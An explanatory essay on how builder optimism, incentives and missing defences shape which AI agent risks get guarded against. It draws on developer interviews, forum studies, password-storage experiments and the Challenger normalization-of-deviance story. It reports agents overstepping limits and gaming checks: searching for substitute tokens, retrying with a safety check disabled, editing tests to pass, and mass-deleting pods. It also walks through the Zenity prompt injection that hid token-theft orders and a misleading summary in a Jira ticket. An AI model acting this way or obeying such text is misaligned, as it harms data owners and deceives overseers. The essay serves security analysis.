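# How the optimism of software builders shapes which AI agent risks get engineered against

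## Builders, agents and the risks they choose between

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools and take several actions in a row towards a goal. The people who build agents, and those who use them to write other software, decide which of an agent's failures to guard against. Observers disagree about the reasons for their choices. Some blame a culture in which software builders value speed and expect to repair faults later. Others blame badly placed incentives, or say that nobody has a working defence against some of the risks.

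Builders include engineers at AI laboratories, developers who put agents into products, professionals who write code with an agent, and hobbyists. Their situations differ a good deal, so a finding about one group may not hold for another. Builder optimism is the expectation, common among them, that a tool's benefits will outweigh its harms and that someone can fix its faults later.

### From chatbot to agent

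A plain chatbot only returns text, so a wrong answer has no effect until a person acts on it. An agent takes the action itself. In *What is agentic engineering?*, the programmer Simon Willison gives the definition "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

The model in an AI agent produces only text. As Willison explains in *How coding agents work*, a surrounding program called the harness gives the model a list of tools and instructions for requesting them. When the model's output contains a request, the harness extracts it, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model continues from that longer text, often with another request, until it reaches the goal. A basic version of this loop takes a few dozen lines of code. In a coding agent, one of the tools runs code.

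Suppose a developer at a small company that sells a booking service asks such an agent, running on a work laptop, to fix a bug that a customer reported on the project's public issue tracker. The agent reads the report and the repository (the project's code and its history), edits some files, installs a package and runs the tests. The laptop also holds a token for the site that hosts the code and a password for the live bookings database. Unless somebody restricts it, the agent can use both as freely as the developer can.

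Two restrictions are common. A permission prompt asks the developer to approve the agent's next action. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach or damage; here it might hold the project's code but neither of the credentials. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post about its own coding agent, describes the drawbacks of both. A sandbox needs new configuration for every new capability, and people who see many prompts stop reading them. Claude Code also has a bypass mode, which turns the prompts off.

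### Five things that can go wrong

A threat model states who might attack a system, how, and what the defenders must protect. Anthropic's threat model for Claude Code lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, an attacker has planted instructions, or the model pursues a goal of its own. Because the list covers actions, it leaves out work that is merely bad. It also has no separate entry for poisoned software that the agent installs. Adding those two, and combining overeagerness with pursuit of the model's own goals because both go past what the user asked, gives five risks.

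Poor task performance is the most familiar risk. The agent fails to fix a booking bug, or its fix breaks the payment page, and the developer loses an afternoon and knows why. Bad security is harder to see. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study based on interviews with 15 professional software engineers and observation of them doing security-relevant tasks with AI assistants, reports that the assistants produced plausible, working code but left out security constraints unless someone asked for them. The task then appears finished, but the company's customers are at risk.

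Accidental destruction happens when the agent misjudges what a command will affect. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a larger case. Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which a cluster runs its software, and queued deletions that would have torn down hundreds of GPUs in the middle of training jobs. Auto mode, a safeguard in which a second model checks each action, stopped it. This kind of damage affects the builder, their colleagues and their employer, and they usually notice it quickly because a branch has vanished or the site is down.

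Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content an agent reads, so that the agent obeys the attacker. It works because a model receives its user's request and a fetched web page as one run of text, and according to *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), there is no rigorous way to separate instructions from data. A label such as "this is for information only" may help but is not guaranteed to.

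In *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison recounts how the security firm Zenity Labs demonstrated the attack on Cursor, another coding agent. Companies often turn support emails automatically into tickets in Jira, a task tracker, so a stranger can create a ticket by emailing support. In its ticket, Zenity told the agent to search the repository for a "rotten apple", a long string beginning with "eyJ". One common type of access token begins that way, and the agent was less likely to refuse this odd request than a plain one to steal a key. Zenity then told the agent to send the string to a website and report only that a timeout problem had been fixed, so a developer reading the summary would have no reason to look further.

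In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named the combination that makes such theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The booking company's agent has all three, since any member of the public can file a bug report, the database password is on the laptop, and the laptop is online. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft but not the injection, so an agent with no way to send data out could still follow a stranger's order to delete files. The main victims are the people whose data is stolen, and the builder may well learn of the theft from them. Some builders never weigh the risk. Willison observes that developers often dismiss prompt injection as the model vendor's problem when they confuse it with jailbreaking, in which a user coaxes a model into saying something embarrassing.

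Attackers can also reach the builder's laptop through malicious dependencies and add-ons. OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance, says in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that coding agents sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and that attackers watch for the invented names and register harmful packages under them. Add-ons carry a similar risk because many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, and a tool's owner can change its definition after the builder has approved it. These attacks first threaten the builder's credentials, and may then affect anyone who later installs the builder's software. They are hard to notice because a package can do its advertised job and copy keys at the same time.

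An agent can deliberately exceed the user's instructions without an attacker or a misunderstanding. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent hit an authentication error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for another token that would work. In another, a deployment failed a safety check and the agent retried with the check switched off. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of the dangers of writing software by prompting, reports that frontier models often modify a test or write a special case for it when they cannot pass it legitimately. The task then appears done, so a builder who checks the result but not the log will probably miss what happened. The risk falls on whoever owns the token or the shared server. This category also includes a model with a goal of its own, although Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it was not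 seeing that in practice.

### Hands on, ship, repair later

Software builders had habits for dealing with faults long before they built AI agents. Levy (1984), in *Hackers, Heroes of the Computer Revolution*, described the students who gathered around the TX-0 computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1950s. Levy used "hacker" to mean an enthusiast who took systems apart to improve them. The "Hacker Ethic" he drew from their conduct called for unlimited access to computers, free information and mistrust of authority, and held that computers can change your life for the better. Hackers had little patience with rules that kept them from fixing a broken system.

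When a program crashed in that room at four in the morning, its author lost only part of a one-hour session. Peter Samson, one of the group, later explained that programming was appealing because once you fix a problem, "it's fixed forever". In a passage that Willison quotes in *How to stop AI's “lethal trifecta”*, *The Economist* attributed much the same assumption to AI engineers, who learned to see a vulnerability as an error that goes away when someone fixes it, and who therefore reach for more training data or a better prompt. That approach works for a bug that nobody is trying to trigger, but Willison argues that a defence that holds 99% of the time fails against an attacker, who will look for the other 1%.

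Facebook made a version of the ethic into company policy. In *Facebook IPO*, the letter to investors that accompanied the company's stock filing, Zuckerberg (2012) described a "Hacker Way" of releasing small changes quickly and learning from them. One saying was "Move fast and break things", on the theory that a company that never breaks anything is probably moving too slowly. Another was "Code wins arguments", which favours people with a working prototype over those raising concerns.

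In April 2014 Zuckerberg changed Facebook's motto to "Move fast with stable infra", meaning infrastructure. The Next Web's *Facebook announces two-year stability guarantee for core APIs* (2014) reported the promises that came with it, including a fix for every major bug within 48 hours. Hoffmann (2014), in *Reckoning with a Decade of Breaking Things*, quotes Zuckerberg's explanation that breakage "wasn't helping us to move faster", because engineers had to slow down to fix the bugs. Under both the old motto and the new one, a fault matters only as much as it slows the builder down. By that measure a failed database migration is serious, but the theft of a customer's data doesn't count until somebody complains, and a fix within 48 hours would not recover the data.

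It is unclear how much of this survives among people who work with agents. Meyer (2023), in *Big Tech goes back to moving fast and breaking things*, saw the large companies returning to the old motto. But Levy was writing about a dozen or so students and Zuckerberg was addressing investors, and neither describes what an engineer does when a security fix would delay a release.

### Faith in the tool and faith in one's own luck

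Believing that a technology will do more good than harm is different from believing that its harms will happen to someone else. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) has a single category for developers who are too hopeful about themselves or about their tools, but a person can have one kind of optimism without the other. Willison, introducing a talk to Claude Code enthusiasts in 2025, described getting "enormous value" from running coding agents with as few restrictions as possible, while being "deeply concerned" about the risks.

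The best-known work on personal exposure comes from psychology. In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, Weinstein (1980) asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On average, they rated themselves more likely than their classmates to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. In a second study, students listed the factors they thought affected their own chances, and another group read the lists. The readers became less optimistic, but their optimism did not disappear, which suggests that people are too optimistic partly because they forget that others have advantages too.

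Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, doubt that such results show a bias at all. Studies of this kind usually take answers on a scale from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely). Imagine people who know their own future, 6% of whom will get lung cancer. Those 6% answer +3. The other 94% know that they are safe and might answer −1. The average is then

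0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76,

which a researcher would read as optimism, although every answer was right. The distortion grows as the bad event gets rarer. In five studies that controlled for it and for related artefacts, Harris and colleagues found no optimism left over.

A survey in which most builders called themselves safer than their peers would prove very little, because a serious attack on one's own agent is presumably rare in any given month. The builders might also have grounds for saying so, if they use a sandbox and their peers do not. A better test compares confidence with results. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), a study of people writing code with Google's Gemini, found that participants who reported earlier security experience tended to write less secure code. It offers overconfidence as a possible reason but does not show that it was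 the cause.

### Why a risk goes unguarded

A builder may leave a risk open deliberately. Software engineering recognises four responses to a risk: accept it, transfer it, mitigate it or avoid it. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of needless caution in coding agents, takes these four from standards published by NIST, the US standards institute. A hobbyist who runs an agent in bypass mode on a spare machine with no credentials has reasonably accepted a small risk. A risk is neglected when nobody weighed it, or when the person who accepted it was risking other people's data.

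One explanation for neglect is that builders have heard of the danger but think it unlikely or expect to fix it later. *Agentic AI and Security* quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who complains that most people developing these systems are "just pretending" that prompt injection isn't there.

Builders may also see a danger clearly but not be the ones it harms, an old theme in the economics of security. A developer who skips the sandbox saves an hour, but the customer loses data if something goes wrong. Companies can also pass risk on to users. When Zenity reported the Jira attack, Cursor replied that it was a known issue and that it recommended users review each MCP server before installing it.

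There may also be no good defence to build. Schneier himself writes that "We simply don't know how to defend against these attacks." Defences have improved since then. In a test that Anthropic commissioned in mid-2026, an outside firm ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But within weeks the researcher Johann Rehberger had an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time, as Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. The lack of a good defence is therefore still a partial excuse for builders, but a weaker one than in 2025.

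For two of the five risks, poor task performance and prompt injection, all three explanations predict the same behaviour. Poor task performance is usually visible, takes up the builder's time and can be addressed with ordinary testing, whereas prompt injection is hard to notice, mostly harms other people and has no complete fix. Discounting, poor incentives and missing defences would each lead builders to work on performance and neglect injection, so this behaviour would not show which of the three was responsible.

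Malicious packages are a better test because the defences are simple: checking that the package exists on the public registry, looking at its age and maintainer, and blocking anything too new. If builders skip those checks, it isn't for lack of defences. Skipping checks has a precedent. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* notes that developers have long disabled certificate validation, the check that a program is talking to the right server, to get their code to work. Accidental destruction is informative for a different reason, because the builder or the builder's employer usually bears the loss. Poor incentives therefore don't explain why a freelancer would leave the only copy of a database within an agent's reach. The freelancer is probably discounting the danger, unless the sandbox was too much trouble to set up.

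Changes over time can also help separate the explanations. If builders discounted a risk, they should behave differently after suffering a loss themselves, even if their incentives and tools stay the same. If incentives were the cause, practice should change when a contract or a court makes builders pay for losses, and hobbyists guarding their own email should already take more care than product developers guarding strangers' email. If builders were only waiting for a defence, they should adopt one soon after it appears. This last test is harder to interpret because defences can reduce functionality. In June 2026, OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits the network requests that could carry stolen data out of ChatGPT. OpenAI's security chief said that it was "not meant for everyone" and involved a loss of functionality, as Willison records in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*,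 so a user who leaves it off may have made a sensible choice.

Knowing about security and privacy incidents seems to do little to make developers more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents, and 147 of 201 knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving them. Those who knew were more likely to approve actions without close review. Their odds of doing so were 2.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78) after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. The 65 developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm if they failed reported more approval without close review than the others did, for six of the seven types of action.

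Ignorance of the danger therefore doesn't explain these developers' behavior well. They may instead discount the danger, care little about harm to others, or have a low opinion of permission prompts. The figures fit all three explanations. A low opinion of the prompts would be reasonable, since people caught a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time in a trial Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid testers. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to ask the developers who click through what they expect to lose, who would bear the loss, and whether they think reading the prompt would have helped.

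## How developers decide which agent risks deserve work

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM about the risks in the agents they were building, which ones mattered most, and what they had done about them. The participants were product developers from different teams, building agents for other people to use in customer support, IT, banking and similar work. The findings may not hold for hobbyists, or for professionals who use a coding agent to write ordinary software.

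### Interviews at IBM

Before the interview, each developer filled in a questionnaire. The developer picked the three principles of most concern for the product from a list of eight that included privacy and accountability, then rated the relevance of the agent risks listed under each. The researchers randomly chose five of the relevant risks. During the interview, the developer ranked them by importance and explained the ranking.

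The developer then chose one risk the team had tried to reduce and drew a bow-tie diagram of it, with the risk in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The developer also added any measures the team used to block a cause or limit a consequence.

The developers in the sample were probably more cautious than most, because IBM had an AI ethics board and its own governance tools, and Lee and colleagues recruited only people who had already worked on agent risks. If these developers don't guard against a risk, teams with less support probably don't either. Each count is the number of developers who raised a subject, so it may miss some who worry about it but didn't raise it.

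### The risks they noticed

Lee and colleagues identified ten risks in the developers' accounts.

| Risk | Developers who raised it (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate output from the model | 19 |
| Actions that nobody can explain or trace | 16 |
| Leaks of personal data or intellectual property | 14 |
| Attacks on connected tools and data, or damage to them | 10 |
| The agent breaking the rules in its instructions | 8 |
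| Results that nobody can reproduce | 8 |
| Unclear responsibility for what the agent does | 8 |
| Errors that build up across components | 7 |
| Delays that build up across components | 4 |
| Unauthorized use of the agent by an attacker | 3 |

Inaccuracy is a bigger problem in an agent than in a chatbot because mistakes accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes a ten-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). One developer of an IT agent required at least 80% performance, believing that anything lower would harm the system the agent was supposed to help.

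The row for connected tools and data covers both attacks and accidents. At one company, the cybersecurity team noticed a developer's agent "trying to find and delete root folder", the folder that contains everything else on a machine, and nothing in the account suggests an attacker was involved. Prompt injection has no row of its own, though a developer whose agent handled bank transactions stressed the need to protect every step from it.

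Nine developers said that agents were too new for their organisations to have established practices or clear responsibilities, so they had to work out the risks themselves. Another eight said they had trouble separating real capabilities from hype. One of them was "trying to dispel what is hype and what is actually useful", which suggests that this developer was not uncritically enthusiastic.

### What moves a risk up the list

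Fourteen developers prioritized risks because they would spoil the agent's work. Thirteen considered whether users would adopt the product, 12 considered failures after launch, 11 considered regulation, and nine considered what clients or the business wanted at the time.

Developers do consider harm to other people, but usually because it affects the product. One developer, whose agent answered questions about credit cards, took hallucination seriously because regulations applied and mistakes could cost users heavily. Another ranked leaks of personal data to outside tools first because "clients are always concerned" about them. This reasoning gives developers no obvious reason to work on a harm that no client, user or regulator would notice, as the incentive explanation predicts.

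Lee and colleagues conclude that developers put product and business risks ahead of end-user privacy. The individual rankings in their appendix, which apparently run from most to least important, complicate that conclusion. Sixteen of the 35 lists include at least one risk of leaking confidential information, and such a risk comes first in 13 of those 16. If the lists were ordered randomly, one would come first in about five.

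Developers ranked attacks much lower. Sixteen lists include at least one of three attack risks: unauthorized use, attacks on connected resources, and injection attacks that cross a trust boundary. Only three of those lists rank an attack first, slightly fewer than the roughly five expected from random ordering. Yet attacks are one of the main ways leaks happen. Masking sensitive output and matching the agent's permissions to the user's prevents many accidental leaks, but can still leave the agent open to a stranger's instructions.

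These numbers are small. The leak risks also appeared only on the lists of developers who had already chosen privacy and security as a main concern, so they ranked high partly because of the method. Still, the rankings suggest that it is too broad to say developers neglect security. The IBM developers cared a good deal about leaks, which a client would complain about, and less about who might cause them.

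Lee and colleagues found that the developers also considered how hard a risk would be to fix, giving higher priority to risks whose fix was poorly understood and lower priority to those whose fix looked easy. Builders who expect to repair faults later might instead have worried too little about risks with no known fix. One developer ranked leaks of proprietary data first because there were many unpredictable ways to make the agent leak, and "the way to mitigate that is not fully understood yet."

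This fits poorly with a simple story about optimism, and with the view that builders ignore risks they have no defence against, since here the lack of a defence was a reason for concern. But the evidence is limited. Only nine developers took difficulty into account, and ranking a risk highly doesn't mean working on it. The developer who ranked leaks first also said the team was short of engineers and had "prioritized other functionalities first."

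Giving easy fixes lower priority makes sense if the fix is nearly done. If nobody has started, "we know how to fix that" becomes a reason to put the work off, which fits builders' optimism. For example, simple checks for malicious packages don't protect against anything until somebody sets them up.

Fourteen developers judged a risk partly by their confidence in the model, tools and architecture. The closest thing to builder optimism in the interviews came from one of them, who no longer worried much about agents calling the wrong tool or passing it the wrong values. The developer's team had adopted ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools, and the developer said its agents "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models."

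It may also be a fair judgment about that particular risk, since larger models do tend to make fewer mistakes of this kind. But "anymore" is a strong word, and the team's error logs would help test it. Better performance on ordinary requests is also weak evidence of how a model will handle an attacker's requests. The same developer was still concerned about other risks, and put incomplete evaluation of the agent at the top of their list.

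### What gets in the way

The most common obstacle was engineering effort, which 22 developers described. A guardrail adds code to an already complicated system, and the team has to maintain it as new attacks appear. Ten developers said the work competed with other business priorities, nine mentioned time pressure, and six mentioned the extra computation. Teams take on these burdens now to prevent an incident that may never happen.

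Fifteen developers described having limited ownership of a risk. An agent often combines parts from several teams, so the person who notices a problem may be unable to fix it. One developer's agent depended on another team's tool. The tool had a vulnerability that was "not a priority for them", so the developer's team had to look for workarounds. In other cases, developers themselves limited what they took responsibility for. One said "I'm the tech guy" and left whatever engineering couldn't solve to the organisation.

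Developers also disagreed about who should answer for an agent's mistakes. One called the agent "just a tool for the office worker" and would blame the worker if it failed. Another did not want a company to fire an employee for something the agent did. If the user is responsible, the product team has less reason to pay for a safeguard.

These decisions don't require optimism. A developer could see a danger accurately and still leave it alone because another team owns the code and the release is due. Lee and colleagues counted 22 developers who described the burden, but some of them presumably accepted it, so the figure doesn't show how many safeguards teams abandoned because of it.

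### Safer often means less useful

Twelve developers described a conflict between reducing risk and maintaining the agent's performance. One said, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". People want an agent because it can handle situations its developer didn't foresee and act without waiting for a person. Many of the available controls take away one of these abilities.

Fifteen developers restricted their agents to fixed actions, responses or formats. Eight limited the agents' tools or how they could use them, seven required a person to confirm or revise the agents' actions, and five gave the agents easier goals. One developer had replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own queries for Jira, the task tracker, to make the product more adaptable, but the results became harder to repeat. By the time of the interview, the team had turned the agent into a "predefined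 workflow" and given up much of that adaptability.

Some restrictions reduce an agent's usefulness much less than others. One developer worked on an agent that could reach both a sales database with confidential data and Google Search, which the company had not approved to receive that data. The team barred the agent from using the two together. This is one way to break Willison's lethal trifecta, because it closes that route out for private data, and the agent can still use either tool separately. Another team designed actions so that people could undo them, which limits the harm from accidents without requiring approval beforehand. Neither approach works everywhere. Two developers pointed out that some actions are irreversible, and undoing a command does not retrieve stolen data.

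A team can also check what the agent does instead of restricting it. Fourteen developers validated the agent's actions or output, often with a second model. This keeps the agent more useful, but 17 developers worried that their controls were inconsistent, largely because many of the controls also relied on language models. One developer said, "you are introducing another point of failure." Rules written into the agent's instructions are similarly unreliable because the agent may break them. Another developer had resorted to a disclaimer and called it "a crappy solution."

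Thirteen developers said that mature controls did not exist, and ten had trouble assessing the risks. A developer who worked on a legal and compliance agent said there was almost no way to tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. Without a way to check answers, a team cannot tell whether a guardrail is worth the loss in performance.

A developer's optimism is hard to infer from an unrestricted agent. The developer may have underestimated the danger, or may have understood it and decided that restricting the agent would ruin the product.

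### What developers discuss in public

Because Lee and colleagues gave developers a list of risks to think about, it is useful to look also at public discussions, where people choose their own subjects. *How Developers Discuss Generative AI* (Rumriankit, Monden and colleagues, 2026) studied the issue tracker where users of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, report faults and ask for features. A keyword search found 43,806 candidate issues from January 2021 to early June 2026, and a classifier filtered these to 25,227 about AI. One researcher labelled a sample of 300 with help from an AI system, and 169 of those passed the filter.

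Of the 169 issues, 49.1% were about fixing bugs, 20.7% were about productivity and workflow, and 8.9% (15 issues) were about security. Hallucination, a common subject of surveys, accounted for 2.4%.

Even 8.9% is probably too high an estimate of concern about attacks. Authentication and sign-in is the only one of the tracker's largest topics with a security label, so some of these people may just have been unable to log in. Worries about sandboxing and about agents approving their own actions appear in smaller topics.

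The low share of security issues could reflect indifference to security, but it could also reflect the normal use of an issue tracker, which is to collect faults in the software. Users have an obvious reason to report a crash, but they can't report that an agent sent a password to a stranger if they never noticed. People who find serious vulnerabilities also have good reason to report them privately. Billing and quotas feature heavily partly because VS Code comes with GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant.

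For *Security Concerns in Generative AI Coding Assistants* (2026), Díaz Ferreyra, Gurupathi and colleagues collected 14,253 comments about Copilot from Hacker News, Reddit and Stack Overflow. Using a keyword search and manual checks, they selected 383 comments, dated June 2021 to March 2025, that expressed a concern about security, privacy or trust. The concerns fell into four areas: exposure or manipulation of training data, insecure code suggestions, licensing, and excessive reliance on the tool. Prompt injection came up less often.

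The forum made a large difference. The 383 comments include 170 of the 3,667 from Hacker News (4.6%), but only 20 of the 2,227 from Stack Overflow (0.9%). People go to Stack Overflow with a specific programming problem, so they have little reason to post a general worry about Copilot there. Commenters on Hacker News often cite research and news, and they mentioned adversarial attacks more often. Reddit users mixed technical criticism with personal opinion and ethics.

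Reddit's 193 comments are 2.3% of its total, but this figure isn't comparable with the others. Reddit produced too many candidates to read, so the researchers kept only those containing one of six words, such as "leak", "privacy" or "security". They would have missed a comment that warned about prompt injection without using any of the six. The dates also matter because Copilot mainly suggested code for much of the period, and a code-suggestion tool gives an attacker less to exploit than an agent that can run commands.

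Licensing was one of the four main concerns in the forums but accounted for 0.6% of the VS Code sample. Developers surely care about copyright whether they are posting in a forum or an issue tracker, but they take each complaint where it might get a response, so neither source shows how they rank risks overall. The forum comments were also mostly negative, but a search for security concerns will tend to find worried people.

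The counting method can change the result as much as the venue can. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) looked at discussions around AI projects on GitHub and on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. About 1% of issues contained an explicit security keyword, such as "vulnerability", but a trained classifier labelled 14% as security-related. Developers evidently discuss security without calling it that, though the study's definition of security was broad enough to include crashes. Runtime compatibility problems were the most common type in a sample of 753 posts that the researchers read closely.

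That sample also suggests that, in these projects, a lack of remedies was a bigger obstacle for models and data than for software dependencies. Dependency problems appeared in 24.0% of the posts and dependency solutions in 23.6%. For exposed or corrupted data, the researchers recorded 77 mentions of a problem but only six mentions of the main remedies. Remedies were also scarce for model problems, which include malicious prompts.

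### Developers secure what someone asks them to secure

A series of experiments on password storage tested whether developers add a well-known protection when nobody mentions it. The experiments predate coding agents, but they can show what a developer would have done under different instructions, which interviews and forum posts can't.

A well-built website stores a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. A hash is a scrambled version that is hard to turn back into the password. The website also adds a random value called a salt before hashing, so that two people with the same password have different hashes. Anyone who steals the database then has to do much more work to recover the passwords. The technique is standard, and software libraries provide it.

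In the early experiments, 40 computer science students wrote the registration code for a social network. Half had instructions to store passwords securely, and the other half had instructions that did not mention security. *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* reports that 14 of the 20 students with the security instruction attempted a secure solution, compared with two of the 20 without it. Twelve of the 14 succeeded to some degree, but neither of the two students in the other group did. Many of the students with insecure code said they would have done better for a real company.

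Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues tested that excuse in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019). They posed as a start-up that had lost its developer and hired 43 freelancers to finish the registration code for a photo-sharing site. They offered either €100 or €200 and again asked only some of the freelancers for secure storage. The main comparison covered 42 of them, because one suspected a study. Thirteen of the 21 who were asked for secure storage submitted a secure first version, compared with four of the 21 who were not. The odds of a secure first version were about 6.6 times as high for those who were asked, with a wide 95% confidence interval (1.4 to 37).

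When a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, the researchers asked, "Could you also store it securely?" Of the 18 freelancers who received this request, 12 then produced a version that met the study's basic standard. The median time for the change was a little over three hours. One freelancer called it "a piece of cake" and finished in ten minutes. Most of these freelancers could have protected the passwords from the start, so the lack of an available defence is a poor explanation for why they didn't.

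Asking developers for security was not always enough. Eight of the 43 freelancers ended up using Base64, which rewrites data in a different set of characters that anyone can reverse. Four of those eight had been asked for security in their original instructions. Students did better when they used Spring, a framework with built-in support for secure storage. Asking for a protection gets developers to attempt it, but they may still need a tool that implements it properly.

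Higher pay did not produce significantly more secure code, though the groups were small. It did make freelancers more likely to accept the job when the offer mentioned security, with 11 of 31 accepting at €100 and 14 of 20 at €200. One freelancer asked for an extra €20 to add the protection. Ten said that security should be part of the client's requirements, an approach that depends on the client knowing enough to ask for it.

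Naiakshina (2020), in *Don't Blame Developers!*, compared the students and freelancers with 36 developers at established companies. The company developers produced significantly more secure solutions than the students, but asking for security still had a significant effect in every group. The company developers knew they were taking part in research, which might have changed their behaviour. Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022), in *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers*, report that repeating the freelancer experiment without the fake company gave similar results, so knowing about the research probably made little difference to freelancers.

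Customers who order a support agent will probably ask for correct answers and quick replies, but few will think to ask that it ignore instructions hidden in a support ticket. If product developers behave like the people in these experiments, many will leave that protection out, even if they would add it on request. Coding assistants also tend to omit security constraints that nobody mentions, so the protection may still be missing if a developer delegates the work to one.

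*Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) raises the worry that constant security reminders would cause fatigue, much as frequent permission prompts lead people to approve actions without reading them. The study tested a gentler approach with 138 developers, some of whom wrote a specification before the code. Those developers stored passwords only slightly more securely than the rest.

None of these studies, from the IBM interviews to the password experiments, measures optimism directly. Lee and colleagues recorded which risks developers considered important, but not how likely they thought each harm was. The forum and issue-tracker studies counted topics, and in one case scored tone. The password experiments recorded behaviour, but a freelancer who stores passwords in plain text might be optimistic, unaware of the danger, or following the client's instructions.

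What the freelancers said afterwards didn't always match their code. One claimed to "write the best code always" after submitting a first version that was insecure. Of the 30 who said they store passwords securely even without instructions, 14 had first submitted insecure code, which is a reason for caution about any interview in which developers describe their own care. Another freelancer defended MD5, an outdated hash function, by saying they had used it many times without a security problem. But freelancers who move on to the next client after handing over their code may never hear about such a problem.

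## How uneventful use turns into trust

The freelancer who defended MD5 because it had never caused them trouble was treating past use without problems as proof of safety. People who run coding agents build up a similar record much faster, sometimes with several sessions a day. The best-known study of what can result from such a record is about a spacecraft.

### The seals on the Challenger

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, even though its engineers had known for years about a problem in the booster rockets. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven crew members died. Vaughan called the process behind the decision normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of an unsafe practice because nothing has yet gone wrong.

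Each shuttle booster came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The designers expected that the gas would never reach the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had burned away part of a ring. They estimated how much rubber a ring could lose and still seal, and the damage was below that limit. The second ring also provided a backup, so they accepted the risk, and the next flight went well.

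Before that decision, engineers took any damage as a sign that the joint was not working as intended. Afterwards, they compared new damage with the amount they had already accepted. Erosion appeared more often in 1984 and 1985, and once reached a backup ring, but each time the engineers found reasons to continue, and each safe return seemed to confirm their analysis. On the evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in the cold weather forecast for the next day. NASA managers challenged the engineers' data, which were thin, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

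The U.S. Army's *When Cutting Corners Becomes the Norm* attributes the decision to both schedule pressure and the run of apparently successful launches. Vaughan also wrote about schedule pressure, but she rejected the idea that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. In her account, they mostly followed NASA's procedures, and each step looked reasonable to the people taking it. If she is right, a safety standard can weaken considerably without anyone being reckless.

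People inside an organisation may also have trouble noticing the slip. *Normalization of deviance*, by Luu, applies the idea to software companies. Luu describes mentioning some ordinary fact about work and seeing the listener's smile turn to horror. One of Luu's examples is a very pleasant employer that lost perhaps half of its new hires in their first year.

### Rehberger's version

Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who later broke Claude Code's auto mode, applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a December 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Willison (2025) quotes its main steps in a piece of the same title. Language models do not follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker can influence what they read, yet companies let their output trigger actions with real consequences. This usually goes well, and companies relax their checks or stop having a person look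 at all because "it worked last time". In Rehberger's words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security."

The comparison with NASA is imperfect. The O-rings came back with damage that engineers could measure, but when a developer approves twenty commands without reading them, a near miss may leave only a line in a log. A builder could therefore drift further than NASA did, with fewer warnings. But the joint design also stayed much the same from flight to flight, while AI models have improved a great deal, so some of the relaxation that worries Rehberger may be a fair response to a better product.

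Users also differ in whether they had a standard to depart from. Claude Code long asked for approval by default, so its users started with one, but a hobbyist who learned to use agents in bypass mode never had a stricter habit to lose. Rehberger was mainly criticising vendors and organisations, so other evidence is needed to show whether individual users behave the same way.

### Willison's forecast

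Willison (2026), in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, applied the argument to individuals, including himself. On a podcast in January 2026, he predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agent security within the year. He said many people were running these agents "practically as root", meaning with full control of the machine. Every time he did so and his computer survived, he thought, "oh, it's fine".

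The worst case Willison imagined was a worm, a program that copies itself from victim to victim. Hidden instructions would take over a developer's agent, which would add the same instructions to any Python or JavaScript packages the developer could publish. Other developers would then install those packages. Willison admitted that he had been predicting a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack every six months, and that none had happened.

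He repeated the Challenger forecast in a spring interview with Lenny's Newsletter. In August he wrote in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* that he "would dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of this year."

By early December 2026, several parts of the forecast had come true separately. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) describes worms that can infect hundreds of packages within hours. Once a developer installs an infected package, the worm steals their credentials for publishing other packages and uses them to spread. These worms are close to Willison's scenario, except that they run as ordinary code and don't need an agent to obey hidden instructions.

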